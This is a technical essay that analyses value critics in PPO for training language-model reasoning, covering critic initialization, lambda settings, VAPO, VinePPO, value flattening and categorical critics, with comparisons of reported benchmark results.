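Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples that taught it to write out its reasoning before the answer. They then trained it with PPO, mainly on past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A program gave a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They started the critic as a copy of a reward model and set both the actor lambda and the critic lambda to 0.95.

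Validation accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. The program checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that earlier tokens in a response tended to have higher advantages.

One explanation is that a reward model is trained only on its score at the token that ends the response. This training doesn't constrain its output at earlier tokens, and in practice the model gives lower scores to less complete text. When such a model serves as the critic, its predictions rise along the response even if the chance of success stays the same. GAE counts each rise as a positive temporal-difference error and adds up these errors, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per token. If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ a token far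 from the end gains an extra advantage of 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favor early tokens and therefore writes shorter responses. This explanation is incomplete, because an error shared by every possible token at a prefix cancels out of the average update. The harm must come from errors that differ between tokens. For example, one token might begin the final answer while another begins a long check of the work. Answering at once succeeds 40% of the time, for an average reward of −0.2, and checking first succeeds 60% of the time, for an average of +0.2. A critic copied from a reward model might correctly predict −0.2 for the nearly finished answer but only −0.8 throughout the first few hundred tokens of the check. At an actor lambda of 0.95, the update depends almost entirely on those predictions. It then favors answering at once by about 0.6,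 although the average reward for doing so is 0.4 lower. The policy learns to skip the check, and accuracy falls.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another cause of changes in response length. PPO often averages its loss over all the tokens of a response. According to the paper, when lambda is below 1, this averaging favors shorter responses if the reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. In the ByteDance experiment, the reward for a wrong answer was −1 and the model probably failed most problems at first, so averaging should have lengthened the responses. The critic's starting point better explains the collapse in length, which disappeared when Yuan and colleagues corrected that starting point.

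### Why the same start worked in earlier RLHF

Two earlier studies with human-preference rewards found few problems with copying the critic from the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared critics started from the reward model with those started from the fine-tuned language model, and found similar results that differed only in stability early in training.

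The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) found an early sign of the problem. In the first few rounds of PPO, a critic copied from the reward model had a higher loss than one copied from the fine-tuned language model. After about 20 rounds, the critic copied from the reward model had a consistently lower loss, and the policy trained with it earned more reward. The report suggests that the high initial loss comes from a fundamental difference between scoring responses and forecasting rewards. Before PPO began, InternLM2's developers also trained the critic for 50 rounds with the policy frozen, a year before the ByteDance study recommended something similar.

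A reward model can thus be a useful starting point if the critic adapts before it does much damage to the policy. Short responses help because the observed reward has more influence on the advantages. At a lambda of 0.95, the reward has a weight of about 9% in the first token's advantage in a 48-token summary, and effectively none in a response of several thousand tokens. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may also have protected earlier policies while their critics adapted, but Yuan and colleagues set it to zero. They also argue that bad updates can do more harm to a stronger starting policy, since a few of them can destroy a pattern of reasoning that took special training to create. They did not test these explanations separately.

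### The reward fades from the critic's targets

The critic could still recover if its training targets were good. But with a critic lambda below 1, the targets for early tokens contain almost no information about the reward. Adding the old prediction to the GAE advantage removes the baseline and leaves

$$\hat{G}_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1}V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_{t+j}).$$

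The reward has the same weight in the critic's targets as in the policy's advantages, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ its weight is close to zero 100 tokens before the end. For earlier tokens, the critic trains almost entirely on its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. If its initial predictions for unfinished text were too low, its targets will be too low as well.

The correction spreads backward from the end of the response, and a target reaches $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens ahead on average. If a critic stored a separate value for each position, started with the same error everywhere, and fit its targets exactly in every round, it would need about 50 rounds to halve the error 1,000 tokens before the end. A neural network can be faster because what it learns near the end may carry over to earlier prefixes, but its errors can carry over too. Its targets also change whenever its predictions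 do, which can make training unstable.

With a critic lambda of 1, the target at every token is the final reward. This makes each target much noisier, but Yuan and colleagues argue that noise harms the critic less than it harms the policy, because the critic learns by regression.

### The two repairs

The first repair is value pretraining, which warms up the critic on responses from a frozen policy, with a critic lambda of 1. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic this way until its loss and explained variance indicated convergence. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret this as the critic first learning the general range of the rewards, then learning which tokens improve the chance of success.

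The second repair is to separate the lambdas. The critic lambda is 1, so that the reward counts fully in every target, and the actor lambda stays below 1 to limit noise in the policy update. Yuan and colleagues call PPO with both repairs VC-PPO. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, they report these scores:

| Method | AIME, average accuracy | AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
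|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| PPO with pretraining alone | 29.4% | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| VC-PPO, with both repairs | 41.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| GRPO, without a critic | 35.8% | 63.0% | not reported |

Pretraining alone prevented the collapse, but PPO still performed worse than GRPO. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO, which uses both repairs, scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. On GPQA, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 49.4% against 48.8% for VC-PPO.

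The length of pretraining also mattered. On AIME, 100 steps gave better results than 50 or 150, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline after 100 to overfitting. But on GPQA, the scores after 100 and 150 steps were almost the same, at 48.5% and 48.4%, while the score after 50 was 43.9%. There is therefore stronger evidence that 50 steps were too few than that 150 were too many.

The table is weaker evidence for the second repair than it seems. In a separate comparison of actor lambdas, the run with both lambdas at 1 scored 29.4%, 66.7% and 46.9%, exactly the same as the row for pretraining alone. The two rows probably describe the same run. If so, the increase from 29.4% to 41.9% shows the benefit of lowering the actor lambda, not of fixing the fading reward in the critic's targets. A test of that fix would compare critic lambdas of 0.95 and 1 while keeping the pretrained critic and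 the actor lambda the same.

Later projects adopted pretraining but often no longer started the critic from the reward model. *VASPO* (2026) built its critic from the policy by adding a new output layer, then trained it for two passes over stored responses with automatically checked rewards. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) also started from a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, and trained the critic alone for the first 30 steps. A critic built this way does not inherit a reward model's low scores for incomplete text, but its new output layer still has to learn to predict reward.

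### Why did an actor lambda of 1 do worse?

Only an actor lambda of 1 removes the critic's bias from the average policy update. But that setting did worst in the ByteDance comparison, scoring 12.5 points lower on AIME than a lambda of 0.99.

Noise is the most likely reason, because at $\lambda = 1$ a token's advantage includes the randomness of every token sampled after it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that the noise in the loss grows in proportion to response length. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the advantage depends mostly on changes in the critic's predictions over about the next 100 tokens. These predictions may be biased, but after pretraining they can be accurate enough that the reduction in noise outweighs the bias.

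A comparison by Qi and colleagues suggests that noise mainly slows training. In their experiments on mathematics with verifiable rewards, an actor lambda of 0.99 improved the training reward fastest, but validation performance then declined sharply. With a lambda of 1, progress was slower and the decline did not occur. Comparing scores at a single point early in training could therefore make 0.99 look better even if 1 would do better later.

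Two other studies seem to contradict the ByteDance result, but the findings may be compatible. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which also used verifiable rewards, reports better training reward and more stable response lengths with a lambda of 1 than with 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on the MATH benchmark at a lambda of 0.95 and came close to it at 1. But standard PPO uses the same lambda for the actor and the critic. If these studies did too, lowering it to 0.95 also removed most of the reward from the critic's targets, and a badly trained critic may explain the poor results. All these results fit together if 0.95 for both networks is worst, 1 for both is better, and 1 for the critic with slightly less for the actor is best, at least early in training.

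### VAPO

In April 2025, a ByteDance group that included Yuan and colleagues combined the two repairs with five other changes in *VAPO*. They again trained Qwen2.5-32B with a verifiable mathematics reward, but this time without fine-tuning on example solutions. VAPO reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO. Three repeated runs peaked at 60% to 61%, and none crashed.

The main new idea was to make the actor's lambda depend on response length, setting it to $1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The advantage then reaches about $\alpha L$ tokens ahead on average, or 5% of the response. A 400-token response gets the usual 0.95, while an 8,000-token response gets 0.9975, which extends the average reach from 20 tokens to 400. For a token 100 places before the end of the longer response, raising lambda from 0.95 to 0.9975 increases the weight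 of the reward from 0.6% to 78%.

The advantages of early tokens still depend almost completely on the critic. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the weight of the reward in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, whatever the response's length. Lambda gets closer to 1 in longer responses, but its effect accumulates over proportionally more tokens. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (Shao and Cheng, 2025) overlooks this accumulation when it states that the advantages approach pure observed reward in long responses because lambda approaches 1.

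Shao and Cheng point out that the length-dependent rule cannot supply information the critic lacks. When one reward arrives after thousands of tokens, the true difference in value between neighboring prefixes may be tiny, and a network that makes smooth predictions may miss the single mistake that ruins a proof. They offer no experiments. A critic trained on final rewards can in principle learn these differences, but whether real critics do is an empirical question.

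The other changes concern the policy update and the data. VAPO allows larger increases in token probability before clipping, and gives every token in a batch equal weight instead of averaging within each response first. An extra loss teaches the policy to imitate its own correct responses. The last change is to sample 512 prompts 16 times each instead of 8,192 prompts once. The developers removed each change in turn:

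| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without repeated sampling of prompts | 55 |
| Without the imitation loss | 54 |
| Without equal token weights | 53 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Without the length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Without pretraining, the responses collapsed as in ordinary PPO, even though the other six changes were in place. This run tests separate lambdas without pretraining, a combination missing from the first study's table. Without separate lambdas, the score dropped to 33. *VAPO* attributes this drop to the fading of the reward, which suggests that the critic lambda in that run was below 1. That run is the closest thing to a test of the second fault. The losses from removing each change add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain over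 PPO, so the changes depend on one another and the table cannot show their separate contributions.

### The margin over DAPO

*VAPO* compares its result with DAPO's 50%. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that uses no critic. VAPO reached that score in 60% of the update steps DAPO needed. Both methods used the same base model and benchmark, and *VAPO* describes the experimental settings as identical, although DAPO's score came from an earlier report.

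The ten-point margin still does not isolate the critic's contribution. Both methods use a higher clipping limit and equal token weights, which VAPO took from DAPO, but only VAPO uses the imitation loss, which requires no critic. Without this loss, VAPO scored 54%, only four points above DAPO. Adding the loss to DAPO would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the critic. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points correspond to three of them.

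### Later comparisons

Researchers outside ByteDance had to rebuild VAPO from its description. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, found no public code that reproduced the published results. Their own version, trained on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, improved quickly but stopped improving after about 200 steps. The policy's choices had become less random too quickly, which probably left too little variety for it to find better solutions.

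They then kept only the length-dependent lambda, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a pretrained critic, and got better results than with their full version. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-dependent lambda had almost the same average over four mathematics tests as an actor lambda of 1, but it scored 3.5 points higher on one test and 3.8 points lower on another. GRPO scored slightly lower than both, but Gong and colleagues measured it after 400 steps, because its performance later collapsed, and measured the PPO versions after 600.

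In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained every critic for 50 steps and used $\alpha = 1$ for VAPO. In October 2026, *TPPO* reported another comparison, in which VAPO scored below PPO and GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. All three groups trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards and limited training responses to 8,192 tokens.

| Comparison | Model | VAPO or its lambda rule | PPO, lambda 1 | GRPO | DAPO |
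|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 | not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 45.3 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 47.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| *TPPO* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | not tested |
| *TPPO* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.5 | not tested |

The scores are averages over different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. No row shows a lead close to VAPO's original ten points. DAPO beat VAPO in both runs by Liang and colleagues, but it generated more tokens during training. With the smaller model, DAPO generated 4.4 billion tokens and VAPO 2.1 billion.

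These comparisons do not refute the original result, because none of them repeats it. The models are much smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, and the recipes are different. For its VAPO baseline, *TPPO* lists the higher clipping limit, the length-dependent lambda and the imitation loss, but not value pretraining, which mattered most in the original ablation. The values of $\alpha$ also vary so much that the same rule can produce very different advantages:

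| Source | α | Weight of the reward in the first token's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | 0.05 | 0.0000002% |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.4 | 8% |
| Liang and colleagues | 1 | 37% |

Developers have continued to use the recipe. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and was trained with value pretraining, separate lambdas and VAPO's original $\alpha$ of 0.05. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small reasoning model trained with a critic lambda of 1 and an actor lambda of $0.5^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the response length. This actor lambda gives the reward a weight of one half in the first token's advantage. The model improved substantially within 59 policy updates, which its developers credit to both the critic and a better starting model.

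Later results support the repairs from the first ByteDance study more strongly than they support VAPO's lead. The ordinary PPO in the comparison by Liang and colleagues used a pretrained critic and a critic lambda of 1. It scored within two points of GRPO on both models, whereas PPO without these repairs had been 30 points behind in the original study. With a sound critic in both methods, the length-dependent lambda scored 1.8 points higher than a lambda of 1 on the smaller model and 0.3 points lower on the larger one.

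## Can a trained critic tell a good step from a bad one?

With a pretrained critic, PPO performs about as well as GRPO on mathematics problems. A critic could be that useful just by separating easy problems from hard ones, without learning anything about the steps inside a response. To judge steps, a critic has to raise its prediction after a good step and lower it after a bad one. Researchers can test this by sampling many continuations from before and after a step. The tests below all used verifiable rewards, mostly for final answers in mathematics, so they don't show how well a critic predicts a reward model's score over the course of a response.

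### Critics compared with sampled values

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on grade-school and competition mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tried lambdas from 0.95 to 1 and chose 1, which gave the reward its full weight in the critic's targets. The fading that Yuan and colleagues described therefore cannot explain the *VinePPO* results.

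Each response was split into steps of about a line or a sentence. From the start of each step, the current policy finished the response 256 times, and its success rate was used as the true value. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.031.

On competition problems, few of the larger model's critic predictions were within 0.05 of the sampled value early in training, but about 65% were by the end. The critic also made some large errors, often giving high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to prefixes from which it almost always succeeded.

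Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. The critic's accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

The critic's error also grew as the response went on, although the outcome usually becomes more certain toward the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization for the early steps of a solution, which resemble its training text, but that later steps vary too much for this to work.

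Most steps hardly changed the chance of success, but a few changed it a lot. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The solution is to find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. One response started computing $f(4)$ instead, and its chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step.

In September 2026, Liang and colleagues repeated the check on newer models, again with 256 continuations per prefix. Their PPO critics had both of the fixes that had made PPO work on long responses. The mean squared error still grew along the response, reaching about 0.15 at the last position tested. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would give at most 0.25. At that last position, when the critic had to pick the most promising of several responses to one prompt, it scored about 15% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of all steps, changes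 in the critic's predictions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the sampled values.

### Sampling the values directly

Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the critic and used sampled values in training. If a step takes the response from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$, its advantage in VinePPO is

$$\hat A = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s') - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s),$$

where each value is the average reward of $K$ new continuations, normally nine. All tokens in the step share this advantage. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and accuracy improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

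VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. Each training step took longer, but the method needed so many fewer of them that it also saved time overall:

| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
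| Reduction in total time needed | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer occupy. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes the policy's text more varied, VinePPO learned faster and PPO diverged. This fits their suggestion that the critic fails on unfamiliar text.

Kazemnejad and colleagues treat the comparison with PPO as a test of value estimates alone, but the two methods also compute advantages differently. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage is $R - V_\phi(s)$, which includes the randomness of every later step. Near a value of 0.5, its variance is about 0.25 even with a perfect critic. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two averages of nine continuations, which has a variance of about 2 × 0.25/9, or 0.056. Part of VinePPO's gain would therefore remain if PPO had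 a perfect critic and kept $\lambda$ at 1. The experiment shows how much accurate step values can help, but it doesn't isolate the harm the critic's errors did to PPO.

The savings also depend on short responses, which these experiments limited to 1,024 tokens. For a response of ten steps, sampling nine continuations from each intermediate point adds about 40 times as much text as the response itself. Doubling the number of steps, with each step the same length, roughly quadruples the extra text. Training reasoning models that write thousands of tokens would require far more sampling, or estimating values at only a few chosen points.

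### Why explained variance looked healthy

PPO's critics in these experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign of good training. Yet these critics did little better than chance at choosing the next step.

The usual formula, which Venkatraman and colleagues apply to each training batch, compares the predictions with observed rewards:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V_\phi)}{\text{Var}(R)} .$$

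An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts $R$ perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference $R - V_\phi$ is the policy's advantage, so explained variance measures how much of the noise in the advantages the critic removes. But it doesn't separate how well the critic predicts differences between prompts from how well it predicts changes within a response.

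Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half. Suppose also that a critic predicts 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the prompt, and keeps that prediction throughout the response. Overall, half the responses succeed, so the rewards have a variance of 0.25. Within each group of prompts, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The critic's explained variance is 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81, even though it has learned nothing about which steps are good.

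A perfect critic would not score much higher. If nothing in the first half of a response affects the outcome, and the outcome is settled from the midpoint on, a perfect critic scores 0.81 in the first half and 1 in the second. That averages to about 0.905, which is less than a tenth of the scale above the score of a critic that knows nothing about the steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used a different version of the measure, which compares the predictions with sampled true values instead of single rewards. This version has the same weakness. At the start of a response, the true value is the prompt's average reward, so the critic in the example scores 1. By the end, every true value is 0 or 1, and the critic's score drops to 0.81.

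Explained variance is still useful for following a single training run. *Unlocking the Critic* compared nine checkpoints of one critic and found a correlation of 0.98 between explained variance and the critic's ability to rank successful attempts at a problem above failed ones. However, both improved with training, and ranking whole attempts is easier than ranking single steps. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of tool use, advantages computed for separate segments of a response beat ordinary PPO only after explained variance had passed about 0.60.

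A low explained variance is more informative than a high one. *EVPO* treats a negative value as a reliable sign that the critic is harming the policy. It tested for a causal link by adding random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic, and concluded that poor predictions do harm the policy. But explained variance can also be high when the policy is failing. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one version of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had already collapsed.

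### Value Flattening

Li and colleagues directly examined how the critic's predictions change within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems, with lambda set to 1 and a reward of 0 or 1. They estimated the true value at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point.

The true values often jumped between neighboring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes went the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this Value Flattening. It appeared throughout training, in both correct and incorrect responses. Over the same period, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but changes within responses made up a smaller share of the variation in its predictions. Explained variance can hide this pattern because it rises when the critic gets better at separating successful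 responses from failed ones.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same effect in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the true value of a square is the chance of getting from there to the goal. They enlarged the grid without changing the training settings. On larger grids, the critic's predictions were smoother and less accurate. With more squares and the same settings, the critic may simply have had too little experience of each square.

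### Does the loss flatten the predictions?

Li and colleagues trace the flattening partly to the critic's loss. At $\lambda = 1$, every token's target is the final reward $R$, so for a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar v - R)^2}_{\text{mean term}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2}_{\text{variance term}} .$$

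The variance term is zero only if the critic makes the same prediction at every token. Li and colleagues call it an implicit variance penalty that pushes the critic toward flat predictions.

The formula is correct for a single response, but a critic trains on many, and over many responses the mean term favors predictions that move in the right direction. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start of a response. The policy then takes a good or a bad step with equal probability, which changes the chance to 0.9 or 0.1. Averaged over the prefixes before and after the step, the losses are:

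| Predictions | Mean term | Variance term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 before and after the step | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 before, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The accurate critic's changing predictions add 0.04 to its loss, but its mean term is 0.12 lower. This holds in general because the true value always gives the lowest expected squared loss, as Liang and colleagues prove in an appendix. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network that could represent the true values, the variance term would cause no flattening.

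A real network may be unable to tell the good step from the bad one. If it can't distinguish them at all, its best prediction after either step is 0.5. If it identifies the step correctly three times in four, its best prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 after a step it identifies as good, and 0.3 after one it identifies as bad. The predicted jump is then half the true one. The critic's predictions flatten because it is uncertain about the step, and they should flatten in that case.

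Too little data has a similar effect. *EasyPPO* derives the expected squared size of the gradient for the critic's last layer, which is proportional to

$$\left(V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s).$$

If the true value is 0.5 and the prediction is off by 0.1, the error contributes 0.01 to the expected squared loss and the randomness of the reward contributes 0.25. Over enough responses, the randomness averages out and doesn't change the best prediction. But in a single batch, it can easily hide a small difference between steps.

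Optimization can also flatten the predictions. Li and colleagues found that the critic represents neighboring prefixes, which differ by one token, almost identically. The gradient for each token is its representation multiplied by twice the prediction error, so neighboring tokens push the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction. The similarity decreases with distance along the response. The critic therefore learns much less from a response of several thousand tokens than one would expect from its length, and an update that raises one prediction also tends to raise neighboring predictions.

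An experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this reading over one based simply on a penalty from the loss. They gave the critic two other responses to the same prompt, labeled as successful or failed, while the policy received only the prompt. Training still used squared error at every token, so the variance term remained. At the last position tested, the mean squared error fell from about 0.15 to 0.05. The correlation between predicted and sampled changes rose from near zero to about 0.2, which is still weak.

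The better-informed critic also improved the policy. Average accuracy on five sets of math problems rose from 43.5% to 50.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 47.9% to 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Without the success labels, the scores were only 44.1% and 48.8%.

### Training the critic on three positions

Li and colleagues tried to reduce flattening by training the critic at fewer points. Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy update stays the same.

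To measure how well the predictions followed the true values, Li and colleagues subtracted each response's average from both. The mean squared error of SP³O's critic was then 36% lower than that of PPO's at 30% of the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP³O trains its critic at these same positions, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere. In the individual responses that they plot at all 20 points, SP³O's critic also followed the sampled values more closely than PPO's did.

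The policies improved too, by much more with the smaller model:

| Model | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP³O also changes how much each response counts in the critic's loss. PPO averages this loss over all tokens in a batch, so a response of 8,000 tokens has 16 times the weight of one with 500. In SP³O, the longer response has four training positions and the shorter one has three. The more even weighting probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Training at 64 positions per response also evens out the weights, but the rewards were close to ordinary PPO's. Rewards were higher with three, four or eight positions, though they varied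 noticeably between runs.

The choice of positions is harder to explain. Training at fixed positions of 20%, 50% and 80% gave a mathematics score of 44.7%, but three random positions gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random positions also limit the variance term to three predictions, and in a long response they are usually hundreds of tokens apart. If the variance term and overlapping gradients fully explained the gain, random positions should have helped too.

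Regularly training the critic near the end of the response may matter more. Without the extra position at 95%, 18.3% of responses were repetitive, compared with 1.1% with it, and the mathematics score was 1.5 points lower. The experiments show that a critic can learn more from fewer training positions, but not why.

### Critics that classify

Another approach keeps every training position and changes the loss. In *Start Classifying* (2026), the critic divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and predicts a probability $p_i$ for each. Its value estimate is the average of the bin centers $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

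$$V_\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i(s)\,z_i .$$

The target for each response is a narrow bell curve, two or three bins wide, around the observed reward. The critic learns with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. PPO then uses the value estimate as usual.

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a critic lambda of 1, each target is one of two bell curves, one near 0 and one near 1. For a prefix with a true value of 0.3, the best prediction puts 30% of the probability on the upper curve and 70% on the lower one, which averages to 0.3. The critic is therefore trained toward the same value as with squared error. *Start Classifying* acknowledges this and attributes the gains to easier optimization and better calibration.

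Its main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five sets of competition problems. The last column gives the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Critic or method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.6% | 40.7% |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| Two bins, success and failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
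| 101 bins, target in one bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| 101 bins, target split between two bins | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| 101 bins, bell-shaped target | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Spreading the target over neighboring bins raised average accuracy, while classification alone and more outputs did not. Spreading it with a wider curve reduced the gain. With a curve about 2.7 times as wide, average accuracy was 16.5%.

On prefixes from AIME 2024, the new critic's predictions were closer to the success rates of 256 continuations than those of the older critic, which was trained with squared error. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 19.4% better. Most of the improvement came from prefixes where the policy was likely to fail and the older critic's predictions were too high.

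However, a critic can become better calibrated without getting better at telling good responses from bad ones. On AIME 2024, the squared-error critic's average advantage was +0.227 for successful responses and −0.597 for failed ones. The advantage is the reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the prediction, so the critic's average predictions were 0.773 and 0.597, a gap of 0.176. The categorical critic's advantages were +0.458 and −0.466, which imply predictions of 0.542 and 0.466, a gap of only 0.076. The comparison is rough because the critics came from separate training runs, but it suggests that the categorical critic corrected the general level of the predictions without separating good responses from bad ones more clearly.

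A calibrated critic's advantages average to zero over all responses, so if only a third of the responses succeed, the positive advantages should be twice as large as the negative ones. *Start Classifying* presents the nearly equal sizes of the positive and negative advantages as a benefit, but equal sizes are correct only when half the responses succeed.

The gains carried over to other settings in the same study, including a second base model (from 15.3% to 17.2%) and questions that require web search (from 44.9% to 47.1%). An outside test was less favorable. *EasyPPO* compared several versions of PPO, including one with the categorical critic, on coding, mathematics and search, with one run each, and only its own method was stable on all three tasks.

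### Does the value fall where the error occurs?

A critic may judge a finished response accurately and still miss the step where it went wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a PPO critic's prediction at the last token as a measure of confidence in the answer. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic gave correct answers higher values than wrong ones 88% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.560 for the confidence that a PPO-trained model stated when asked.

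Within responses, however, the value fell when the policy flagged a contradiction, resorted to guessing, or had used many tokens without much progress. It did not fall at the earlier mistake that led to the contradiction. Similarly, it rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that produced the conclusion.

Wu and colleagues explain that the critic predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake that usually ruins the answer lowers the chance of success immediately. In an example from *TPPO*, the sampled value fell by 0.992 after the false claim that an equation's only solution was $x=0$. But if the policy usually catches a kind of mistake, the true value hardly falls after one, and the critic is right not to react. Wu and colleagues base their observation on sample responses and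 report no sampled values for them, so the critic may have missed real drops in value or correctly ignored mistakes that the policy usually catches.

If the critic does react too late, the effect depends on the actor's $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the mistake would get no penalty, and a later line that points out the contradiction would get a negative advantage, even though noticing the problem gives the policy a chance to fix it. The policy could then learn to stop checking its work. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's late reaction only adds noise.

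### Better rankings in a text game

Critics have done better in a setting where each step has a visible result. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested a PPO critic in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is 1 for completing the task within 40 steps. At each step, the policy proposed four actions, the researchers tried each one in a copy of the game, and the critic estimated the value of each resulting situation.

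Always taking the action with the highest value raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% when taking the action the policy proposed most often. Only a small part of the gain came from identifying actions that finished the task at once, since a rule that checked only for those reached 59.5%.

In a separate test on pairs of actions, the same critic looked much weaker. It ranked only 57% of 195 pairs correctly, but the researchers estimated each action's chance of success from just three continuations. If two actions really succeed 60% and 50% of the time, three continuations of each put them in the right order only 63% of the time, excluding ties. Even a perfect critic would seem to make many mistakes on close pairs. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these pairs correctly. A small advantage at each step can also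 add up over a game of up to 40 steps.

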